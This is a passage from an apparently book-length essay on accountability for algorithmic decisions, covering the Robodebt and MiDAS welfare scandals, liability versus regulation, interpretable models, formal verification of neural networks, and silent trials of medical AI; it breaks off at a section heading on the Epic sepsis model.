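Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish justifying a model from contesting a decision. Justifying a model means showing that it is reliable and legitimate for everyone it will be used on, which they say is the job of its developers and the authorities who use it. Contesting a decision means finding what went wrong in a single case, which is left to the person affected. Robodebt recipients had to contest their debts one at a time because the government had never justified the method. If 1,000 people prove that averaging was wrong for them, the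 operator corrects those 1,000 debts and can keep using averaging.

Even an individual challenge needs evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. Challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system's behaviour succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Selection almost certainly explains much of the gap, as Stewart says, since strong cases attract good lawyers, who are better at getting evidence. One researcher did all the coding, which is a further limitation. The figures can't show that getting evidence would make a typical claim succeed, but they are consistent with the ordinary point that a person told only "your risk score was 0.73" has little basis for a challenge.

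The people who did challenge Robodebt produced useful evidence that the government failed to act on. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017), found that better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of the problems. But it accepted the debts as "accurate, based on the information which is available to" the department. That standard could never have exposed the fault, because it took the department's income assumptions as given. If the department assumes that a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight, a debt of A$6,793.80 counts as accurate whether or not she earned that amount. The royal commission later found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had helped to procure an Ombudsman's report on the scheme.

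Deanna Amato's circumstances closely resembled the worked example. She had worked full-time for half a year and then claimed a student benefit. She brought a test case in 2019, when the system had been running for four years, and the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

### What it cost and who paid

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average claim was roughly A$4,070, and those who paid lost an average of A$1,970. In 2023 the prime minister put the number of people at 526,000. Many paid because they couldn't prove they owed nothing or because the government took the money directly, but a live record that counted money coming in would have made the high proportion who paid look like success.

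Repayment could not undo some of the harm. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence to the royal commission, which also learned of a third death that appeared to have resulted from one of the letters. According to the commission's report, as quoted in the Department of Social Services' transcript, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the scheme cost A$971.4 million to run and unwind, and saved A$406.2 million. The government had introduced it to save money but lost about A$565 million.

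The government cancelled or refunded the debts, and in 2021 it settled a class action for A$112 million. At the time, Murphy saw little evidence that officials had known they were acting unlawfully. The royal commission later made thousands more documents public, and the claimants sought to reopen the case, arguing that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland said this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if approved.

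The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. People who repaid money on a debt based wholly on averaging can take a fixed A$1,750. Those who repaid nothing can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some other loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered, which is less than a third of the number who had faced an unlawful debt. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and individual payments to begin in mid-2028, so someone wrongly billed in 2016 may wait twelve years for an individual payment.

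### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan had made a similar mistake slightly earlier. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to decide that claimants had committed fraud, often with no human review. According to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system also spread earnings evenly over a period and could treat the resulting mismatch as a sign of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and claimants who didn't answer in time could be found guilty by default. They then owed the alleged overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount.

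Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), a journalist's account, reports that the state's review found errors in 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the system made on its own. An earlier review of 22,427 such cases found that 93% were wrong. Staff had played some part in a further 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. Human involvement may have lowered the error rate, though staff may also have received different kinds of cases. Either way, staff involvement was far from an adequate safeguard.

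The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022, after seven years of litigation, it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. Some claimants had gone bankrupt in the meantime, which refunds could not undo.

### Rules beforehand or lawsuits afterwards

Both governments eventually paid. Should the prospect of paying have been enough to make them careful? The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard analysis in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Society can make people pay for harm after they cause it, or it can set safety requirements in advance. Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between these approaches, and each favors one approach or the other in the two cases.

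| Consideration | General tendency | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Favours liability if the injurer knows more than a regulator would | The departments had the records and the legal advice | The agency had the claim files and could examine the rules |
| Whether the injurer can pay | Favours regulation if the harm exceeds its assets | The government could pay | The state could pay |
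| Whether the injurer can escape suit | Favours regulation if many victims won't or can't sue | Debts were small, recipients had little money, and key documents stayed hidden | Many people missed the notices, and the state disputed their right to damages |
| Administrative cost | Usually favours liability, because its costs arise mainly after harm | Distribution was slow and expensive | The class action took seven years |

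Two inequalities show why the second and third considerations matter. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a harm of size h by d. The precaution is worth taking if c is less than d × h. But an injurer who has assets of w and a probability q of having to pay will take it only if c is less than q × d × (the smaller of h and w).

Suppose a $1 million review cuts the chance of a $100 million harm by ten percentage points. It prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. A company with $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the review saves it only $2 million on average, which is still more than the review costs. But if the company also has only a 30% chance of having to pay when the harm occurs, the review saves it $600,000, and it will skip the review.

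On the first two considerations, liability should have worked well against both governments, because they knew the risk or could easily find it out, and they could pay. They were able to carry on largely because of the third. A person with a A$4,000 debt seldom has reason to hire a lawyer, even if 433,000 people together have a claim worth hundreds of millions.

Shavell's analysis also assumes an injurer that responds to its own costs, which fits a company better than a government department. Taxpayers fund the compensation years later, when the officials and ministers who made the decision may have moved on. Murphy wrote of the "profound asymmetry" in resources, capacity and information between the state and the recipients. The government could afford to pay damages, but for the same reason the threat of having to pay them may have done little to deter it.

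The cost of the lawsuits further weakens the usual case for waiting. The new Robodebt settlement allocates up to A$60 million for administration, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs, and A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation, so distributing about A$440 million could cost as much as A$108.5 million. A worked example and a properly considered legal opinion would have cost almost nothing by comparison. However, a rule requiring advance review would also apply to harmless systems, and reviewing those would cost money too.

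Robodebt still complicates the case for regulation, because Australia already had an ombudsman, a privacy office, a tribunal and a body overseeing government legal work. In her preface, quoted in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA, Commissioner Catherine Holmes found them ineffective at hindering the scheme. She also remarked on "how little thought was given to how it would affect welfare recipients". A regulator that relies on the operator's account of its own system has no better information than the people who receive the letters.

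Shavell thought the two methods often work best together, and that seems right for algorithms like these. Someone independent should check what anyone can derive from the design, and people should be able to sue over harms that a reasonable check would miss.

### When it is fair to put others at risk

Deploying the algorithm could still be objectionable even if a well-funded compensation scheme satisfied the economic argument. The agency in the opening example would be exposing claimants to a risk they never accepted, for a saving that goes mostly to others. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, addresses this problem in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of its use to judge its risks and benefits from that experience. Introducing such a technology into society is then a kind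 of experiment on the people it affects.

Medical researchers normally ask each participant for consent, but this is hard to do when a technology affects a whole population, because one refusal could block it for everyone. Van de Poel lists 16 conditions for experiments, adapted from medical ethics, and four of them replace individual consent: the people affected should be informed, they should be able to influence the experiment, they should be able to withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it.

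Robodebt shows why approval alone is not enough. An elected government's Cabinet approved the measure, but the document it relied on concealed the use of averaging. Recipients had no say in the design. They could leave only by giving up benefits they were entitled to, and even then they could still face a debt for past years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting welfare advocates before changing the system and frontline staff while designing programmes. It also recommended that departments document their assumptions and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. These measures are practical ways to give influence to people who can't realistically withdraw.

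Under van de Poel's conditions on justice, vulnerable people should either not be exposed to the technology, get extra protection or benefit particularly from it. Hazards and benefits should be fairly distributed. Harm should be reversible, and where it isn't, the people harmed should receive compensation.

By these conditions, Robodebt would be less fair than a triage score even if the two had the same error rate. A patient whom the score puts too far back in the queue also belongs to the group that benefits from better triage, whereas a Robodebt recipient bore the risk of a false debt so that the budget would improve. An operator can narrow the difference by compensating people quickly, and by suspending recovery while someone disputes a debt, as the royal commission recommended. Suspension is better than compensation because it prevents a temporary accounting error from leading to an eviction.

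Another of the 16 conditions is that there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. The Robodebt experiment failed this condition and should have been stopped, because the government could have found the fault by working through the calculation on paper instead of testing it on 433,000 people's finances.

The list is less helpful when conditions conflict. Giving vulnerable patients extra protection might mean leaving them out of a trial, and then nobody learns whether the algorithm works for them. Van de Poel gives no formula for weighing one condition against another, and probably no single formula would suit both a hospital and a welfare office.

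### The people harmed by waiting

Delaying deployment can also harm people. If the triage score is as good as it appeared in the invented hospital trial, 60 of every 10,000 patients treated while a committee deliberates will deteriorate unnecessarily. Researchers have similarly estimated how many deaths could result from delaying driverless cars.

Nobody can name those 60 people. Each looks like an ordinary patient who became worse, and no family will learn that the unused score would have moved their relative up the queue. The patients whom the score misses but a nurse would have caught are much easier to identify, because their scores are on record, and they may have a lawyer. Thomas Schelling similarly observed in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968) that people will give generously to save a particular person but much less to prevent deaths among a population.

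The consequences an institution faces for its errors can make it too cautious or too bold about deploying an algorithm. A hospital may be sued over a patient its new algorithm missed, but hardly ever for declining to buy an algorithm that would have saved someone, so it has reason to be too cautious. A welfare agency has reason to be too bold if the people it harms seldom sue and the savings appear in this year's budget. General advice to move faster or slower will therefore be wrong for one of them.

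The argument against delay is strongest when the same people face the new errors and stand to gain. Before knowing the outcome, a patient who might be any of the 200 who will deteriorate would choose the score over the nurses, because it cuts her chance of being missed from 35% to 20%. That reasoning fails if she already knows she belongs to a group the score serves badly, such as patients with a condition it tends to miss.

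The argument against delay also needs evidence that the algorithm is better. The expected A$1.7 billion in savings would have benefited taxpayers who were just as hard to identify as the hospital's 60 patients. Its supporters could have told anyone who urged the government to wait that delay was costing those taxpayers money. But the savings depended on debts that a single worked example would have called into question, and waiting a week to do that calculation would have harmed nobody.

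## Arguing from the model before release

One worked example on paper would have exposed Robodebt's averaging error. An operator that argues from the model makes such checks more systematically.

Rodu and Baiocchi hold that arguing from a model requires people to understand its mathematics well enough to reason about its future behaviour without going back to the data behind it. A long list of past successes isn't enough, because the next case may be unlike any of them. Reaching this understanding also takes time. They compare model reasoning to barter, in which traders weigh the peculiarities of each pair of goods, and outcome reasoning to an economy with money, in which one number makes everything comparable.

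### Checking a triage score on paper

Suppose the hospital has fitted its triage score to old records and obtained this formula:

s = −4.6 + 0.03 × (age − 40) + 0.12 × (breaths − 16) + 0.02 × (pulse − 75) − 0.02 × (pressure − 125) − 0.15 × (oxygen − 97)

Breaths and pulse are per minute, pressure is the upper blood-pressure reading, and oxygen is the percentage saturation of the blood. The probability that the patient will deteriorate within a day is then:

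p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For a 40-year-old with the normal readings in the brackets, s is −4.6 and the risk is 1%. For a 70-year-old who takes 24 breaths a minute and has a pulse of 100, a blood pressure of 110 and an oxygen level of 93%, s is −1.34 and the risk is 21%, above the hospital's 10% cutoff. Each 0.7 added to s roughly doubles the odds of deteriorating.

Before they see any of these weights, the doctors and nurses should write down which way each reading ought to move the risk, roughly how far, and where they don't expect the relationship to be a straight line. They should also note what happened to the patients in the records, including any treatment. The order matters because people can find a reason for almost any number once they have seen it.

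Then they check the direction of each effect. Here all five are as expected: risk rises with age, breathing rate and pulse, and falls as blood pressure and oxygen rise. A surprising sign would need an explanation, but it wouldn't always be a mistake. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment on how people use models, with a formula for apartment prices that gave the total number of rooms a negative weight. The formula already counted bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area, so an extra room may have meant smaller rooms.

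The size of each effect is easier to judge after converting it into odds.

| Change in the patient | Added to s | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years older | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 more breaths a minute | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Pulse 30 higher | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Blood pressure 30 lower | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Oxygen 10 points lower | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The formula gives the same 3.2% risk to an 80-year-old with normal readings and a 40-year-old taking 26 breaths a minute, though many doctors would worry far more about the 40-year-old. Worse, a 40-year-old with an oxygen level of 87% and no other abnormal reading gets 4.3% and stays in the ordinary queue, although any triage nurse would call a doctor. The weight on oxygen may be low because nurses called doctors for such patients in the past, and as a result few of those patients deteriorated.

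Checking extreme values exposes another fault. Someone who has overdosed on opioids may breathe six times a minute while a mask keeps their oxygen level normal. The formula gives this patient a risk of 0.3%, less than a third of the figure for a healthy person of the same age, because it uses a straight line for breathing rate, which raises the risk for fast breathing and so lowers it for slow breathing. A test on old records would hardly reveal the problem, because if five of the 10,000 test patients breathe that slowly, getting all five wrong barely changes the average error.

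The hospital can fix both faults by constraining the model. It can stop the breathing term from going below zero and add 0.5 for every breath under 12, which raises the overdose patient's risk to 17%. It can also double the weight on oxygen, which raises the risk for the 40-year-old with 87% oxygen to 17%. The hospital can't estimate these numbers from its records, which contain too few overdoses and too many patients whom nurses treated promptly. The numbers come from the doctors' judgement, and the hospital should label them that way. It then has to refit the remaining weights and repeat the checks, because changing one weight shifts the others.

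Finally, the hospital publishes the formula, the list of expectations and the weights it set by hand, and lets outsiders dispute them. A patients' group might point out that people with chronic lung disease often live with low oxygen levels. Under the doubled weight, a 70-year-old whose oxygen level is always 89% would get a prediction of 21% on a good day, and would go to the front of the queue even if she came in with only a sprained ankle. The doctors introduced this error when they corrected another, and people who live with the disease are the most likely to notice it. Outsiders may also argue that the formula, even if sound, predicts the wrong thing.

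### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known argument for this kind of checking comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s. It tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened and reanalyses some of the data.

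Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions in the original project. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the best network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the method behind formulas like the triage score. On another, the network scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

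The project also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Invented numbers can illustrate the danger. Suppose 20% of asthma patients would die if treated at home, but only 8% die after intensive care. Among other patients, 11% die. A model that gives asthma patients an 8% risk matches the records and will predict well on held-back records from the same hospitals. But if a hospital uses that prediction to send asthma patients home, 20% of them will die. More test data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in it also received intensive care.

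The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without asthma patients. They rejected the network anyway, because they had no way of knowing what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received especially aggressive care and so appeared safe. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same misleading pattern, because they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

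Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible but still readable model to 14,199 of the patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model adds up one curve for each of 46 inputs, plus ten terms for pairs of inputs. A doctor can look at each curve separately and see how much each value of that input adds to the risk. The team also tested the method on hospital readmissions, a much larger problem with almost 4,000 inputs.

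| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests (many trees combined) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (many trees combined) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves plus pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable model matched or beat the complex models on both tasks, though the comparison didn't include a new neural network. It found the asthma pattern again, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may get more care and get it sooner. The team's fear of undiscovered faults was apparently justified. An abstract for a later AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says that the 1990s network had probably learned the chest-pain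 pattern too. Nobody noticed, because the rule-based system had produced no rule about it.

The curves also exposed problems in the data. The heart rate curve looked odd, and the records turned out to contain no heart rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero. The age curve dropped after 100, probably because the data included so few people that old. In a later set of slides, Caruana (2022) fixes this by preventing the predicted risk from falling with age. He also says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, whereas a hospital wants to know what will happen if it changes the care.

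Repairing the model still takes judgement. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining changes the other curves. A model retrained without asthma might still underestimate the risk for patients who wheeze, because wheezing is also an input. They suggest setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But nobody can estimate the size of that increase from the records, because so few patients with asthma went without intensive care. The method also worked because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous in someone with pneumonia, and they would probably have missed a false pattern that fitted their expectations.

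### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that operators should use readable models for all high-stakes decisions. She mainly disputes the belief that a readable model has to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or number of arrests, she finds little difference between complex and simple methods. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by understanding a model's results, then finding and correcting errors in the data.

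Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. According to Rudin, a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information about each person, so if clerks make independent errors in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Anyone can see what the three-rule model leaves out by reading it. COMPAS ignores how serious the current offence is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't allow for it.

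Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, show how small such models can be. One of their examples predicts rearrest within two years for anyone with more than three prior crimes, and no rearrest for anyone else aged 26 or over. Only people under 26 with three or fewer prior crimes need a further check of their record. Rudin and Carlson accept that neural networks perform best in computer vision, but say that most methods perform about equally well on many other problems. Simple models did about as well as complex ones in the Georgia parole contest, which supports their claim.

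There is good evidence that readable models can match black boxes on tables of meaningful measurements, but it doesn't show that they always will. Rudin, whose experience is wide, writes that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but that is one researcher's experience. On the first pneumonia dataset, the neural network beat logistic regression by 0.09, which is a lot to give up. The newer readable model might have closed that gap, but Caruana and colleagues tested it on the other dataset.

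### Explanations added afterwards

Many operators try to avoid the choice by keeping the black box and adding an explanation, usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that the simpler model must be wrong about the black box in some cases, because if the two always agreed, the operator could use the simpler model alone.

An explanation can also agree with an algorithm in most cases and still describe it poorly. Score A in the triage contest flagged 1,000 of 10,000 patients. The explanation "this algorithm never flags anyone" agrees with the score in 90% of cases, but it is wrong about all 1,000 patients the score sends to the front of the queue.

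An explanation can agree with the black box every time and still describe a different calculation. Suppose an algorithm scores defendants using age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A second model that uses race to imitate the algorithm could make much the same predictions. If that model were used to explain the score, a defendant would be told that his score was high because he is Black, even though the algorithm never used his race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a simple model containing race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

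Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. In Rudin's example, the map explaining why a photograph of a dog might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map explaining why the same photograph might show a flute.

A readable formula doesn't have these problems, because it is the calculation that produces the score. The hospital can enter six breaths a minute and know what score the formula will give. Trying this on an imitation of a black box shows only the imitation's output, which is most likely to differ from the black box's on unusual patients, because the imitation had few such cases to learn from.

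But a regulator may not need to understand everything about a model. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models a lender that builds a credit score and a regulator with somewhat different aims. The regulator can understand only a simple description of the score. It can insist on a score simple enough to understand completely, or it can allow a complex one and set limits on what the description shows. In their model, insisting on simplicity is best only if the ideal score is easier to describe than the difference between what the two parties want. In practice, this means their aims are far apart or a simple score predicts almost as well as a complex one.

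The test used credit records with more than 500 inputs and over 200,000 borrowers. Without restrictions, the lender approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Requiring a very simple score reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse. Limits based on a general-purpose description of a complex score reduced the gap to 0.9 points. When the description focused on the inputs most closely related to group differences, the gap almost disappeared and the predictions remained good.

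This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a simple formula must be fair. It is a weaker reply to Rudin, because the simple score was a linear regression on a few variables, and a set of curves like Caruana's might have done much better. The regulator also knew to look for racial gaps, but nobody in the pneumonia project would have thought to order an audit of chest pain. The method is better for investigating a known worry about an operator's motives than for finding faults that neither the regulator nor the operator has noticed.

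### Proving what a network will never do

Some black boxes allow a stronger kind of argument called formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tested. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied it to prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

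The original ACAS Xu design stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 small networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and rates five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover every combination of distances, angles and speeds.

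The Reluplex program searches for an input that breaks a property, and proves the property if it can show that no such input exists. This is difficult because each of the network's 300 internal nodes adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Once the nodes that pass on zero are specified, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities that a standard method can solve, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex starts with a trial solution that breaks some of the nodes' rules and corrects it step by step, trying both possibilities for a node only when corrections alone don't work. Often it had to do this for only about a tenth of the nodes.

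| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" rates better than a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
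| The advice is consistent within one particular set of situations (six versions) | 1 each | Proved for 4, false for 1, no answer in time for 1 |

The single failure in the last row was a real fault. The network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 failures in the second row occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. The developers decided that this was acceptable and that they didn't need the property they had set out to prove. They may have been right, but their decision shows how much the value of a proof depends on people choosing the right property.

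Katz and colleagues left it to future work to prove that aircraft following the advice would avoid collisions. They also didn't fully guarantee their proofs, because the program rounded its numbers for speed. It checked that the rounding errors stayed small but didn't rule them out. An operator still needs a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, to connect such proofs to actual flights. Waymo has to make a similar connection for its driverless cars.

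Verification programs now compete in an annual contest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 programs and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in all. The 2026 sets still include the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 adjustable numbers each. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million, which is still many times smaller than a large language model. Its inclusion shows only that somebody proposed it and at least one team voted for it.

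The problems are also narrow. A typical one is to determine whether any small change to one particular image would change the network's answer. A new format for stating problems lets programs compare two runs of the same network, and the 2026 contest used it for problems about whether the ACAS Xu networks' outputs move in only one direction as an input increases. A hospital using a triage score computed by a neural network would want a similar proof, that the predicted risk never falls when a patient's oxygen level falls.

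Rounding remains a problem. Many verification programs analyse networks as if arithmetic were exact, but the computers that run the networks round numbers, so an answer very close to a boundary can depend on the software. The 2026 organisers tightened their rules on this but say they still can't settle such cases independently of the software. A team lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a right one.

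Writing a verification program has become much easier. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on the program that came second in the 2026 competition, over two months. Deciding what to verify hasn't become easier in the same way. A program can check a condition like "the other aircraft is directly ahead" because it is a statement about the network's inputs. Whether a patient will deteriorate is a fact about the patient's future, so no proof about a triage network can show that it flags the right people. A program could have checked whether asthma ever lowers the predicted risk, but only if someone had thought to specify that property.

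### Do people see the errors?

All the checks on a readable model assume that people who can see how it works will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used two or eight features. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its prediction. All versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

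Because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, it valued a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see the two-feature formula corrected this error less than people who saw only the prediction, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Those who saw the formula gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

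In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. The researchers suspected that the formula had taken people's attention away from the apartment. To test this, they warned randomly chosen participants in the fourth experiment that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse again, but with it they did as well as the others.

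The participants were members of the public paid a few dollars to value apartments. Doctors reviewing a triage score would know far more and have more at stake. The participants also used a finished model on one case after another, whereas the pneumonia researchers were examining a model for faults before release. The experiments therefore don't show that expert review fails, but they are a good reason for the hospital to collect its doctors' expectations before showing them the weights, and to deliberately include unusual patients in the cases they review. They also suggest that displaying the formula on a nurse's screen could make errors harder to catch during a shift.

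### Reliability without understanding

Some philosophers deny that an operator needs to understand an algorithm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that nobody is certain how lithium steadies mood. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so even a good explanation does not guarantee that a treatment works. If careful tests show that a black-box model is more accurate than an interpretable one, London thinks that insisting on the interpretable model may harm patients. He would restrict each system to the task on which it has proved reliable.

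Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, give this view a theoretical basis. They argue that people can justifiably believe an algorithm's results if the process producing them is reliable, even when nobody can follow that process. Their evidence for reliability includes technical verification and validation, tests of whether results hold up under changed conditions, a record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that a justified belief doesn't settle what a doctor should do, because the patient's values also matter.

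The pneumonia network is a hard case for this view. It was the most accurate model in tests on past patients, yet it would probably have sent people with asthma home. London could answer that those tests showed how well the network predicted deaths under existing care, not what would happen if hospitals followed its advice. That seems right, but then only a trial on patients could establish the network's reliability, and someone has to decide beforehand whether such a trial is acceptable. The researchers made that decision by looking at a readable model. London's argument is therefore much stronger for an algorithm that has already been through a trial than for one that has not.

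London has good evidence, though, for his warning against trusting a good explanation. After a heart attack, people who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the extra beats as expected.

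Rodu and Baiocchi use drug regulation to argue the opposite, but their claim that agencies require a mechanism as well as a trial is too strong for the United States. Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but not a known mechanism. If a drug's mechanism is unknown, federal labelling rules tell the manufacturer to say so on the label, as lithium's does.

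Knowledge of how a drug works still affects what the regulator asks for. Before a company gives a new drug to people, it has to submit laboratory and animal studies, which help the regulator decide whether a trial is safe enough to start. In draft guidance from 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration also lists evidence about a drug's mechanism among the things that can support approval after one good trial, instead of the two it has traditionally expected.

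## Testing on past records and in silent running

Before an algorithm affects anyone, an operator can test it on held-back records, then on records from another site, and finally in silent running on current cases. These tests don't change how people are treated, so a failure doesn't harm them.

### From old records to current patients

The hospital's comparison of scores A and B was a held-back test. It showed how well each score ranks patients much like those it learned from, but a single overall figure can hide large differences. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) checked models on seven sets of health data, the largest with 99,492 records from US hospitals. On those records, the AUC, the ranking measure used for the pneumonia models, differed by 0.26 between demographic groups. Moving the cutoff changed the decision for up to 49% of patients. A hospital has little reason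 to skip either check, since it can run both on records it already has.

A test at another site is harder to pass, because the patients, equipment and record-keeping differ and shortcuts the model learned at the original site may stop working. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth that had performed well in development. In an external test on 87,662 deliveries, its AUC was only 0.60, and refitting it to the local data raised this to 0.75. A model that passes such a test might still fail at a third hospital.

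Silent running, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* calls silent evaluation, takes place where people intend to use the algorithm. So unlike the other two tests, it also checks the equipment and software that supply the algorithm's data.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model they had built in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-back images, but in a silent trial on 523 kidneys it fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney. The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger and had a different mix of left and right kidneys, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files.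 Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

Nobody would have found that fault by reasoning about kidneys or rerunning the old images. But silent running can also miss faults, because it records what happens under existing care. It wouldn't have exposed the pneumonia network's error about asthma, because hospitals would have kept sending patients with asthma to intensive care while the network ran.

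Researchers also have no agreed way to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes huge variation in how they conduct these trials and what they measure. To interpret a claim that an algorithm has passed one, readers need to know how many patients the trial covered and what counted as a correct prediction.

### The Epic sepsis model

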